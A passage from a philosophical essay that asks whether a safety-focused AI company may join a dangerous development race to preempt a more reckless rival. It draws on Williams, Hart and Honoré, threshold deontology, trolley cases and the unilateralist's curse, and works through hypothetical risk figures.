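Every calculation so far has given Rival a percentage, as if it were a virus or a faulty machine. But people run Rival, and they could decide not to build. If Careful stays out and Rival's system then kills everyone, Careful's managers could say that Rival was responsible, not them. If Careful enters and Rival cuts its safety work to keep up, Careful's managers could say that Rival was responsible for the extra danger too.

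### George and Jim

The best-known discussion of the first excuse is Bernard Williams's essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), which describes two men who are in a difficult position because of other people's plans.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has small children and poor health, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man says that the laboratory will carry on even if George refuses, and that the job would go to someone without his scruples, who would probably pursue the research more eagerly.

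Jim is on a botanical expedition when he comes to a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim the guest's privilege of shooting one villager himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers are begging Jim to accept.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would think both answers obvious. Williams thinks the answer is wrong in George's case and supposes it is probably right in Jim's, but he denies that it is obvious. He is attacking the doctrine of negative responsibility, which holds that if I am responsible for anything, I must be just as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I bring about myself. He thinks consequentialists can't avoid this doctrine because they care about which states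 of affairs come about, so it makes no difference to them whether an outcome results from somebody else's decision.

Williams objects that this leaves out Pedro's role. If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill twenty people, but Jim will not have made him do it. If the captain claimed that Jim's refusal left him no alternative, he would be lying. Williams also thinks the doctrine attacks people's integrity. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and a utilitarian would tell him to set that opposition aside because another chemist is enthusiastic about them.

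The older chemist's advice to George is a small version of the preemption argument, but Careful's case for entering is weaker in one respect. George would take the zealous chemist's place and could do good just by working slowly. Rival would still be in the race if Careful entered, and Careful would have to work fast enough to beat it.

Integrity is also an unreliable objection to building AI. Integrity means staying true to one's deepest commitments, whatever they are, so a manager who has wanted to build AI all her life would be more likely to betray herself by staying out. Williams remarks that the villagers quite properly have no interest in Jim's integrity, and the world's eight billion people have no more reason to care about the manager's.

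Jim's case is more useful to a developer, because even Williams leans towards thinking that Jim should shoot. The man Jim would shoot is also in danger from someone else, as are most of the people Careful would endanger. But that man will certainly die if Jim refuses, whereas most of the people Careful would endanger would probably have survived Rival. Jim also knows what will happen either way, and he can hear what the villagers want. So someone could think that Jim may shoot and still think that Careful may not enter.

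### What the utilitarian can say back

In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against three objections from Williams's essay, starting with the one about integrity. A natural reply to that objection is that any serious morality will sometimes require people to give up what they care about most. If George's great commitment had been to developing nerve gas, few people would think that a good reason to let him continue.

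A utilitarian can also say that negative responsibility is less harsh than it sounds, because it need not be about blame. She can blame Pedro far more than Jim and still hold that Jim ought to shoot. Williams says he uses "responsibility" in a fairly modest sense, which comes from a person's ability to think about what he ought to do and decide. He also grants that hardly anyone would accept it if Jim said the shooting was none of his business.

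Even if Careful were fully responsible for whatever it failed to prevent, it would be responsible for 6 points rather than Rival's full 20, because on the original figures its entry lowers the total by only 6. Someone who rejects negative responsibility would say that Careful is responsible for none of those points, because Rival's managers could have stopped whether or not Careful entered. But this doesn't show that Careful has no reason to stop them. If a man pushes a child into a pond, I still have to pull her out even though I am not responsible for the push.

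### Provoking someone who acts freely

Now suppose that Careful enters and Rival hurries in response, raising the risk from its system from 20% to 28%. Careful has done more than fail to prevent the added risk, since Rival would have been more careful if Careful had stayed out. But nobody forced Rival to hurry.

Philosophers and lawyers call this a case of intervening agency, because another person's free choice comes between the first agent's act and the harm. *Causation in the Law*, the classic legal account by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, holds that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed" act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, as long as the two are not acting together and the second either intends the harm or recklessly risks it. Rival fits this description quite well. Its managers know what they are doing, they have no agreement with Careful, and although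 they don't want a catastrophe, they are reckless about causing one. By this test, Rival alone is responsible for the added danger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law* illustrates the intuition behind the principle. Someone wrongfully blocks a footpath, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If she falls in, the person who blocked the path has caused her injury, but if a passer-by throws her in, it is natural to attribute the injury to the passer-by. Honoré defended such limits by pointing out that without them, a student who passed an exam would have to share the achievement with every parent, teacher, doctor and grant-giver who had made it possible.

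That is a good reason to have *some* limit, but it doesn't show that the limit should fall at the next free choice. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) says that on the common view, an intervening person weakens responsibility the way a resistor weakens the current in an electrical circuit. He lists several attempts to decide whether this happens, including Michael Zimmerman's "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), and quotes Scheffler's judgement that the idea is still "an intuition in search of a foundation".

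Sceptics suspect that we blame someone less for harm that depended on other people's choices only because we often can't predict those choices. If we remove the uncertainty, the intuition weakens. Imagine ten people who stand in a line and pass logs to a fire, knowing that it will kill a woman trapped in the house. Only the last of them throws the logs on. It is hard to believe that the other nine would be more responsible if all ten had stood in a circle around the fire and each thrown logs on it.

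The courts don't apply Hart and Honoré's formula consistently either, according to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a study of English criminal cases. If a suspect holds a hostage in front of him and a police officer shoots and kills the hostage, the suspect is still responsible for the death, even though the officer may have acted freely, and carelessly enough to be liable for damages. The study argues instead for the philosopher Joel Feinberg's suggestion that the more predictable a person's reaction is, the less it reduces the responsibility of whoever prompted it.

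A reaction is expectable if people generally react that way, or if it is unusual but the first agent had special reason to expect it. Companies generally speed up when a competitor appears. Careful also has special reason to expect this of Rival, since its whole case for entering rests on the belief that Rival is too reckless to be trusted with AI.

Feinberg also considers how much provocation the second person needed, which helps Careful's case. If a trivial stimulus is enough to provoke someone, his own character explains most of what he does. A company that abandons its safety tests as soon as anyone competes with it was barely committed to them. The first agent can't use this excuse if he deliberately exploited the weakness, but Careful would much prefer that Rival not react.

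Intention matters a lot in such cases. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, shows why with characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one version he shoots Mouzone, with an 80% chance of success. In the other he truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar freely chooses to kill Mouzone, and does. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both versions. He thinks Omar is still to blame too, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same act.

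If that is right, someone who provokes a free choice can still be responsible for it. But Stringer intends the killing, whereas Careful doesn't intend Rival to hurry. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing is plausibly responsible for it too, though less than fully to blame. Careful would belong in this group if it entered without seriously considering how Rival would react. If it considered Rival's reaction carefully and entered only because total risk would still fall, it might not be reckless. That depends on whether the benefit justified the danger, which is the question premise 3 was supposed to answer.

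### Supplying the means

Careful could also make Rival more dangerous by giving it something to use. Bazargan-Forward describes a woman who borrows a car for an illegal street race from a friend who knows her plan, and then injures a pedestrian. In another of his cases, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The worker didn't want this and may not have foreseen it, though he could have. Bazargan-Forward thinks the friend and the worker are both accountable, meaning that the victims could rightly demand compensation from them if the racer or the vandal got away.

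Stolen model weights are much like the bulldozer. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. If Rival stole Careful's weights because Careful had guarded them badly, Careful would be responsible for some of what followed, even though the theft was a crime. One criticism of Anthropic that Carlsmith lists is that it narrowed its security rules to exclude theft by employees with access to the weights. He hadn't looked into the decision in detail and thought it might have been reasonable.

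Bazargan-Forward adds that the vandal wrongs the worker as well as the owner of the damaged property. The vandal uses the worker's mistake for a purpose the worker rejects, and so makes him liable for harm he never wanted. Careful would likewise have its own complaint against a thief. That complaint would be harder to make against a Rival that merely hurried, because Rival would be reacting to Careful's entry without using anything of Careful's.

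Published methods are more like the borrowed car if Careful knows who will use them and how, but usually it doesn't. A paper on making models more efficient may help a hospital, a university and Rival at once, and Rival might have found the method a month later anyway. Bazargan-Forward limits his discussion to cases where the harm would not have happened without the first person's act and where that act made the harm significantly more likely. A paper that saved Rival a month might meet both conditions if Rival would have discovered a dangerous flaw during that month, though Careful could hardly have known that when it published.

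In the English case *Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords held that a man who supplied heroin did not cause the death of the adult who freely chose to inject himself with it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds it strange to treat an addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice. A rival's managers are a much better model, so a developer could cite the ruling with more confidence than the drug supplier could. But the ruling concerns when a court may convict someone of a crime, and a company can be morally responsible for much that no court would punish.

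A developer is harder to blame for what its former staff do. When a researcher trained by Careful moves to Rival, she freely chooses to go, and Rival freely chooses how to use her skills. Careful has no right to make her stay. If training someone were enough to make an employer responsible for her later work, OpenAI would be responsible for what its former employees do at Anthropic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a longer causal chain, in which a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the child born as a result grows up and murders someone. No one thinks the doctor is responsible for the murder.

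One way to draw the line is to ask what made the conduct risky. Under what lawyers call the risk theory, people answer only for the kind of harm whose risk they increased. Model weights are guarded mainly because a thief could misuse them, so a thief's misuse is the kind of harm that careless guarding makes more likely. People don't usually think the chance that a pupil will leave makes hiring and teaching dangerous. But many critics object to entering the race because competition makes everyone hurry. If they are right, Careful can't dismiss Rival's haste as an unrelated accident.

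### The responsibility ledger

With Rival's risk at 28% and an even race, total risk is 18%. Careful's own system accounts for 4 of those points. Rival accounts for the other 14, of which 10 would have been there at its original level of care:

4 + (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 8) = 4 + 10 + 4 = 18.

The last 4 points are the provoked ones. The number of points Careful is responsible for depends on how much Rival's free choice reduces Careful's responsibility for those 4.

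| Effect of Rival's free choice | Careful's own system | Provoked risk that Careful answers for | Careful answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off responsibility | 4 points | 0 points | 4 points |
| Halves it | 4 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| Does not reduce it | 4 points | 4 points | 8 points |

The first row follows Hart and Honoré, and the last treats Careful as if it had provoked Rival on purpose. The middle row represents the views on which a free choice reduces responsibility without removing it. No one has worked out why the fraction should be a half rather than a third or nine tenths.

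Holding one company responsible for a risk doesn't reduce the other's responsibility for it. Rival is responsible for its 14 points in every row, just as Omar remains fully to blame for killing Mouzone. In the last row, both companies are responsible for the provoked 4 points, so their shares add up to 22 points even though the total risk is only 18%.

Careful also should not discount the same points twice. Bazargan-Forward notes that the first person in a chain usually imposes less risk than the second, because the second may never act. If there were only a 50% chance that Careful's entry would make Rival hurry, the provoked risk would be 2 points instead of 4. That reduction already accounts for the chance that Rival won't hurry, so Careful would need a further reason to halve the 2 points again on the grounds that Rival chooses freely.

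If a limit applies to each developer, the choice of row can decide whether Careful may enter. A 5% limit on the risk Careful may impose would allow it to enter if it were responsible for 4 points, but not if it were responsible for 6 or 8. A ban on imposing any serious risk would keep it out in every row.

The rows matter less to someone who gives extra weight to the harm Careful causes. As before, let such a death count *w* times as much as one that only Rival answers for. On the original figures, entry was wrong if *w* was above 2.5. Now Careful's entry still removes 10 of Rival's original 20 points, but it adds 4 points of its own and 4 provoked ones. If Rival alone answers for the provoked points, they still kill people and still count at the ordinary rate, so entry is wrong if

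4*w* + 4 > 10,

which means if *w* is above 1.5. If Careful answers for half of the provoked risk, the limit is about 1.33, and if it answers for all of it, 1.25. Most of the fall from 2.5 comes from the provoked danger itself, whoever is to blame for it. A manager who thought that a death Careful caused was twice as bad as one it failed to prevent would have entered on the original figures. She should now stay out, even if she thinks Rival's haste is entirely Rival's fault.

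Even a company that never wins, and so adds no risk of its own, can provoke risk. If its presence raised Rival's risk from 20% to 28%, it would have provoked 8 percentage points of risk and removed none.

### Free agents or a force of nature

Critics can accuse AI developers of a double standard about their rivals. To justify building risky AI, a developer argues that its rivals will build it whatever anyone does and that their risks are posed, in Anthropic's word, "unavoidably". But when critics point out that its own products have made those rivals hurry, the developer replies that they make their own decisions.

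Some developers could be guilty of this. Suppose Careful announces that its entry will cut the risk from 20% to 14%, leaving out the 4 points that entry adds by making Rival hurry, because Rival's haste is Rival's own choice. But Rival's decision to build is just as much its own choice, and Careful takes credit for halving the danger from that. Entry reduces the total risk from 20% to 18% if Careful counts everyone's systems, and raises it from zero to 4% if Careful counts only its own. Careful can reach 14% only by counting the reduction in Rival's risk and omitting the increase, though both depend on Rival's free choices.

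Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on rivals freely choosing to copy a careful company's methods. A developer that counts those choices among the benefits of its entry must also count any free choices by rivals to cut corners among the harms.

Carlsmith avoids this mistake, because he counts any worsening of the race by Anthropic among the harms when he judges whether the company does more good than harm. He also says that some companies seem ready to charge ahead whatever anyone else does. Anthropic could still make them hurry, because a company determined to build may go faster when it has competitors. But both predictions need evidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states can influence whether their opponents race at all, through cooperation and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence. If competition can lead Rival to raise its risk by 8 points, Careful should at least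 ask whether something else could lead Rival to lower it.

A choice can be both free and predictable. I can be sure that an honest friend will return my wallet, even though she could choose to keep it. Likewise, Careful can predict that Rival will build, and still blame Rival for it and try to prevent the harm. People often have reason to prevent harms they are not responsible for, which is why I have to help the child in the pond. So a developer may deny blame for the provoked 4 points, as long as it counts them when deciding whether to enter.

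Critics who want Careful to stay out may seem to have a double standard of their own. They may hold Careful responsible for Rival's haste if Careful enters but not for Rival's catastrophe if Careful stays out, although Rival chooses freely in both cases. They can reply that entering gives Rival a new reason to hurry, while staying out leaves Rival with the plans it already had, just as Jim's refusal would leave Pedro with his orders.

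If the critics are right about that, Careful can no longer justify its entry by saying that it would be guilty of endangering people whatever it did, and that it has merely chosen the smaller offence. It is left with a reason to rescue people, and such reasons have limits. To reach the child in the pond, I may certainly ruin my clothes, and I may probably take a stranger's boat without asking. It is much less clear that I may drive the boat at full speed through a crowd of swimmers. I would have to justify the danger to the swimmers, and it wouldn't be enough to say that somebody else had pushed the child in.

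## Catastrophe as a reason to override a constraint

If the boat were carrying the only medicine that could save a city from an epidemic, many more people would let it speed through the swimmers. They may still think that endangering swimmers is usually wrong, but that the constraint against it can be overridden when enough is at stake.

An argument of this kind, called a lesser-evil justification, holds that someone may do what would ordinarily violate people's rights because it prevents a much greater harm. Threshold deontology allows such exceptions. Rawling, in *Deontology*, defines a threshold constraint as a ban on a kind of act "but only up to a certain threshold". The view is still far from consequentialism. McNaughton and Rawling (1998) point out in *On Defending Deontology* that anyone who refuses to kill or torture just to make the world slightly better has already rejected direct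 consequentialism, whatever she would do in a dire emergency.

Careful's managers could therefore accept a constraint against endangering people and still claim an exception, since no emergency seems worse than the death of everyone on Earth.

### Nozick, Nagel and Moore

In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick raises the question of whether people may violate side constraints to avert "catastrophic moral horror," but says he hopes "largely to avoid" the question. His discussion of tools on the next page suggests why an exception would be awkward for him. If somebody lends you a tool on condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless the gain is large enough, Nozick says it is still a tool, even with regard to that condition. If we may use people whenever enough depends on it, they too seem to be tools, even if the gain required is very large.

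In *War and Massacre*, written during the Vietnam War, Nagel (1972) defends the absolutist view that nothing can justify acts such as murder and torture. But he thinks we should respect these prohibitions only until the case for violating them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain." Past that point a person may have no choice but to do something terrible, and even then, Nagel writes, "It does not become all right." He thinks the world can lead someone into a moral blind alley, where every course is wrong.

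Nagel's view is of little use to a developer who wants to conclude that it *may* build, since Careful could say at most that both its options were wrong. Nagel also says that people often enter blind alleys through their own fault, as when someone gets engaged to two people at once. A company that helped to start the race would be similarly at fault.

Careful could reply that Nagel's prohibition doesn't apply to it, because the prohibition covers what we deliberately do to people and Careful doesn't want its system to kill anyone. Nagel accepts that a death we foresee as a side effect isn't murder, though it may be wrong for other reasons. But he is wary of redescribing killings as side effects. When an army bombs a village to kill the guerrillas hiding there, he thinks the army clearly slaughters the civilians too.

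According to Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that the same act becomes permissible, and perhaps required, when enough lives are at risk. Careful asked only for permission, but if the act is required, its managers would no longer be free to stay out.

### Where the line falls

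Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is a thousand lives, why not nine hundred or two thousand? With a threshold of a thousand, we must let 999 people die rather than torture one person, but we may torture that person once one more life is in danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology reports an odd consequence he draws from this. Someone one life short of the threshold could pull another person into danger, and would then be allowed to kill an innocent person to save the whole group.

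Careful could do something similar. Suppose the threshold is a billion expected deaths. Entry lowers Rival's risk by 10 percentage points, which prevents 800 million expected deaths, so Careful must stay out. If Rival's risk were 25% instead of 20%, entry would lower it by 12.5 points and prevent exactly a billion, so Careful could go ahead. Careful could therefore make its entry permissible by first making Rival more dangerous, perhaps by guarding its own model weights badly. A reader's comment on *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* suggests that our distrust of harmful rescues may have evolved because it is easy to create a crisis and then "solve" it by sacrificing other people.

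A threshold deontologist could refuse to count any danger the agent has created. She would still have to say which rules apply once the threshold is passed. If only consequences matter after that, every percentage point that Careful adds to its chance of winning lowers total risk by 0.12 points and saves an expected 9.6 million lives. Careful would then be permitted to run a test that was certain to kill a thousand engineers, as long as the test raised its chance of winning by one point. Few people who would make an exception for catastrophes would accept that.

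Moore's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) replies to Alexander that the same rule applies on both sides of the threshold: the most stringent obligation prevails. On this view, the duty not to torture one person is stronger than the duty to save two others and weaker than the duty to save a million. The threshold is the point where the duty to save becomes the stronger one, so nobody has to pick a number. This explains why there would be a threshold, though not how to find it. That may not matter much for cases far from the threshold, just as we can tell that three grains don't make a heap without knowing how many do.

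A vague threshold is more worrying when the person applying it wants a particular answer. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, warns that thresholds are open to political abuse because people have so much freedom to decide which acts a constraint covers and when it gives way. Nagel had the same fear about governments at war. Once they start calculating, he wrote, they can always bring in "speculations about the future of freedom, peace, and economic prosperity." Careful would be judging its own case with its own estimates, and it could make a fortune by deciding that the constraint gives way.

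### Size or ratio

With eight billion people alive, Careful's 4 percentage points of risk amount to 320 million expected deaths, and the 10 points it removes from Rival's risk amount to 800 million. Whether that is enough to override the constraint depends on what the threshold measures.

If the threshold measures the size of the harm prevented, Careful passes easily, since its 800 million is 800,000 times a threshold of a thousand lives. If the threshold measures the ratio of harm prevented to harm inflicted, Careful's ratio is only 2.5 to 1. Deontologists generally refuse to kill one person to prevent five murders, so Careful's ratio, which is half as good, would fall far short if risking lives were as hard to justify as taking them.

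*Law, Economics, and Morality* (Zamir and Medina, 2010) defends constraints that yield only when enough is at stake. In an article responding to the book, Wonnell doubts that any single ratio of lives saved to lives taken could be right. We might think it permissible to kill ten innocent people only to save ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The same ratio would forbid dropping an atomic bomb that killed ten million people but saved the whole human race, then seven billion, because the ratio would be only 700 to 1. Wonnell thinks these are separate moral issues with no linear solution.

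This suggests that extinction is worse than its death toll, which a developer might welcome. But Careful's system would kill everyone if it failed, whereas Wonnell's bomb leaves humanity alive. Any extra weight we give to extinction therefore applies to the 4 points as well as to the 10, and the ratio is still 2.5 to 1.

Ordinary people also seem to go by the ratio of lives saved to lives taken. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a man called Harry can save people from a terrorist attack only through a plan that kills bystanders. Most participants were confident that he shouldn't kill 99 people to save 100. Participants were about evenly split on killing one to save two, although the net gain is also one life, and most were confident that he should kill one to save a hundred. In a follow-up, the average answer hardly changed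 whether Harry would kill one to save two, ten to save twenty or a hundred to save two hundred. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, likewise conclude that the ratio matters rather than the difference between the two numbers.

Nelkin and colleagues think people may be right about this, since killing a hundred to save two hundred looks like killing one to save two, a hundred times over. If so, the size of the catastrophe doesn't strengthen Careful's case, which would be just as good if it were endangering a village of eight hundred people at the same odds. But 2.5 to 1 is slightly better than the ratio at which the participants were evenly divided, so they might judge Careful less harshly than most deontologists would. The survey is evidence against the assumption that everyone abandons constraints when many lives are at stake, though it can't show who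 is right.

### The same stakes on the other side

High stakes can also make a constraint stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sliding scale on which the threshold for overriding a constraint rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes far more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. If Careful cites the enormous harm it might prevent, it must also admit that it might inflict an equally enormous one. Häggström compares his taxi driver, who endangers four lives, with the head of an AI company, who endangers eight billion, and counts the difference as a reason for the executive to show more restraint.

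If the threshold rises in proportion to the possible harm, the stakes cancel out and only the ratio matters. The result is the same as counting each death Careful causes *w* times, where entry was wrong if *w* was above 2.5. The encyclopedia notes that a sliding scale may be equivalent to a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does herself, and treats this as a problem for anyone who wanted a distinct theory. The equivalence is also a problem for Careful, because the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1 if its entry raises Rival's risk to 28%.

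### Chances of saving and chances of killing

Either everyone lives or everyone dies, so there is no possible outcome in which 320 million or 800 million people die. If flaws in the two systems are independent, as before, there is an 87.6% chance that Careful's entry makes no difference to who lives.

In the standard cases for overriding a constraint, a hidden nuclear device *will* kill a million people unless someone acts. Careful's case, by contrast, would fail Nagel's demand for extreme certainty for two separate reasons, since Rival's system probably won't kill anyone and the percentages are themselves in dispute.

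Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists should stop treating a risky choice as a certain one multiplied by a probability. He says that when an agent can't know that an act is in her power, the actions open to her are essentially different from those she would have if she knew. Careful can only choose to try to save humanity from Rival, so it can't easily claim the permission that someone might have if she could be sure of saving 800 million people by killing 320 million. But Careful isn't choosing to kill 320 million people either. If we stop counting expected deaths, we must do so on both sides, and we are left with a company that would expose everyone to a 4% chance of death in an attempt that will most likely change nothing.

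Häggström has a different worry about such sums, that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm gives strange results. That is a good reason to be cautious about the calculation when the risk is one in a million, but chances of 4% and 10% are much too large for the worry to apply.

People in the experiments treated uncertain harm differently from uncertain rescue. In one scenario, Bob can fire a rocket to destroy a missile that will otherwise kill five people, but the rocket may kill bystanders. Participants responded the same way whether the rocket was certain to kill one person or had a 1% chance of killing a hundred. But they generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for certain, and generally opposed sacrificing four for a 1% chance of saving 500.

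Nelkin and colleagues suggest that this might be reasonable. We always have a duty not to kill people or put them in serious danger, but we have more freedom in deciding how to help. Lowering someone's chance of dying also does nothing for her if she would have lived anyway, and in four out of five cases, the people Careful wants to protect from Rival would have.

One result is more favourable to Careful. Participants were confident that Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of death from zero to 25% in order to save two people, but that he shouldn't raise it from 75% to 100%, even though each plan adds one death on average. They seem to have objected most to making a death certain or nearly certain, and Careful's 4 points are far from doing that.

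### Diverting a threat or adding one

Careful wouldn't need to appeal to a catastrophe to excuse its plan if the plan were like turning a trolley. In the standard case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can switch it onto a siding where it will kill one. Most people think she may do so, and some think she must, although they would condemn a surgeon who killed one patient to save five.

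One explanation is that the bystander doesn't use the man on the siding, since the five would be just as safe if he weren't there. Careful can say the same of the people it endangers. Another explanation is that she only redirects a threat that already exists, whereas people who save others by creating a new threat usually act wrongly. It's less clear that this explanation helps Careful.

Careful could argue that the threat is already coming, because somebody is going to build a system that may kill everyone. All Careful can do is divert the threat, like the bystander in the trolley problem, by building a system that is less likely to kill everyone. Its case would be better than the bystander's, because the bystander kills a man who was safe, while almost everybody would be in danger whichever developer built the system.

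But Careful leaves Rival's system alone and builds its own, which is like sending a second trolley down the line in the hope of blocking the first. One way to tell a diverted threat from a new one is to ask what the act would do without the original threat. With no runaway trolley, the bystander could have thrown the switch without hurting anyone, but if Rival went bankrupt the night before Careful switched its system on, Careful's system would still have an 8% chance of killing everyone. By this test Careful adds a threat, as Bob does when he fires his rocket.

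Some deontologists make another exception, for killing people who are doomed anyway. If everyone in a lifeboat will starve unless the others kill and eat one of them, the killing only brings forward a death that was coming. This exception covers very little of what Careful does, because only 0.8 of its 4 points fall in cases where Rival's system would have killed everyone too. Leaving those cases out of both figures improves the ratio from 2.5 to about 2.9.

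Adding a threat isn't always wrong. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest in a wildfire's path so that the wildfire runs out of fuel. Their fire is a new threat that would burn houses even if the wildfire had never started, but most of us are glad they light it. The people in the burning houses have little reason to care which fire reached them, so Carlsmith's doubts about victim-based views apply here too.

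The firefighters' plan works only because burned ground can't burn again. If the wildfire could cross the burned strip, they would only have started a second fire. Likewise, Careful's plan works only if its system stops Rival's. If Rival builds anyway, total risk rises to 26.4%. Careful would then have diverted no risk, and it couldn't defend building as the lesser evil, because staying out would have been less dangerous.

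## When every developer can give the same reason

Firefighters don't let everyone who feels confident burn a strip of forest to stop a fire, but the preemption argument has no similar restriction on developers. Premise 3 lets any developer build if doing so lowers total risk, and any developer can believe this about itself. Each can also claim to be the most careful, though at most one can be right.

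A company doesn't have to be the safest to justify joining the race. Suppose Careful and Rival are already racing at even odds, for a total risk of 14%, and a third company with a 12% risk wants to join. If each company then has a one-in-three chance of winning, total risk falls to 13.3%, so the newcomer may join under premise 3.

That leaves out the race effect. Suppose four equally careful companies are thinking of entering the race against Rival. Every company in the race has the same chance of winning, and each entrant makes every other company's system 4 points more dangerous.

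| Careful companies that enter | Risk from each one's system | Risk from Rival's system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 20% | 20% |
| One | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Two | 12% | 28% | 17.3% |
| Three | 16% | 32% | 20% |
| Four | 20% | 36% | 23.2% |

A company that considers only its own entry sees total risk fall from 20% to 16%. If all four companies enter for this reason, the total rises to 23.2%. A defender of premise 3 can answer that they have misapplied it, because once one careful company is in the race, a second would raise the total and so isn't permitted to enter. That is correct, and if the companies decided one after another, with the right figures, only the first would enter. But companies often make such plans in private and at the same time. The second company can also easily reply that the first isn't as careful as it says.

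People often object to an excuse by asking what would happen if everyone used it. Glover (1975) considers this question in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the essay, he was unimpressed because the answer depends on how we describe the act. The answer for "telling a lie" is different from the answer for "telling a lie to prevent a murder." Likewise, it would be terrible if everyone built dangerous AI, but fine if everyone built it only when that made people safer.

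Glover also saw that a permission can do harm when people hear about it. If people generally believed that they may do things that seem wrong whenever doing so makes no difference, they would rationalise terrible behaviour. Keeping the permission secret could prevent this, but AI companies can hardly do that, since they use their reasoning to recruit staff and win public trust. Once Careful has explained why it may build, the next company can give the same reason.

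### Judging one's own case

Suppose Careful and Rival are equally dangerous, at 20% each, but each puts its own risk at 8% and the other's at 20%. The managers of each will conclude, perhaps with complete sincerity, that their developer's presence cuts total risk from 20% to 14%. The actual risk is 20% whether one developer builds or both do, and any race effect makes it higher.

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith listed ways the job might distort his judgement. He could come to depend on the salary, own shares that would lose value if the company held back, and spend his days among people who shared the same outlook. He planned to arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave. He had also heard people complain that Anthropic's staff overestimate how far the company will depart from ordinary commercial incentives, but he found this hard to assess from outside.

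Attachment to one's work can bias judgment, as money can. It led Bengio to assume for a long time that other people would fix any catastrophic danger in time. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints Coxon's resignation statement, which calls entering the AI "endgame" a "hubristic gamble." Coxon thinks people should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way before they try to make superintelligence safe in a hurry.

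Careful's estimate may still be right, just as a surgeon who earns more by operating may be right that you need the operation. But you would be wise to also ask a doctor who won't earn anything from it.

### The most optimistic company acts

Things can go wrong even if everyone is unbiased and unselfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Whether the planet gets cooled depends on the most optimistic country's estimate, which is likely to be too high. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

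In their model, an initiative has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it with a random error that is as likely to be too low as too high. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If F gives the distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the initiative is harmful, and the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the errors in agents' estimates. A single agent will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. If money and pride biased every agent's estimate upward by one standard deviation, the chance with four agents would rise to 94%.

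The curse doesn't apply straightforwardly to a choice between Careful's system and Rival's, because the model assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, while the preemption argument depends on this mattering a great deal. It does apply to a group of similar companies wondering whether the world needs another safety-minded developer. If three of the four in the table decide against becoming one, the fourth should consider what they noticed that it may have missed.

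Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent should assume it is the most optimistic of the group when it estimates the value of an action. In one version of their model, true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do. An agent should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. If the estimates of companies like Careful are typically off by 6 points, an expected benefit of 6 points only just reaches the threshold for four companies.

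Tan connects the curse with his "saviour premium", the incentive to race that comes from believing one's rivals are less safe. That incentive would exist even if the belief were true. The curse adds a reason to suspect that the belief is false, because the companies that join the race for this reason will tend to be those that have most exaggerated their own advantage.

Joseph Rotblat's story shows how misjudging a rival can matter. In 1939 the Polish physicist realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom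 and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

They propose that people in this position defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote among those able to act. For AI, the result would depend heavily on who votes. Someone who thought the technology too dangerous to build would never have founded a company to build it, so a vote among developers would leave out many of the people most likely to say no. Rival might also vote while intending to ignore the result, in which case the others could fairly exclude it.

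Deference has drawbacks too. Daniel Ellsberg would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues with access to them, most of whom presumably thought he shouldn't. A pause that needs every company's agreement has a similar problem, because the company with the lowest opinion of pausing can block it.

### Norms that others already break

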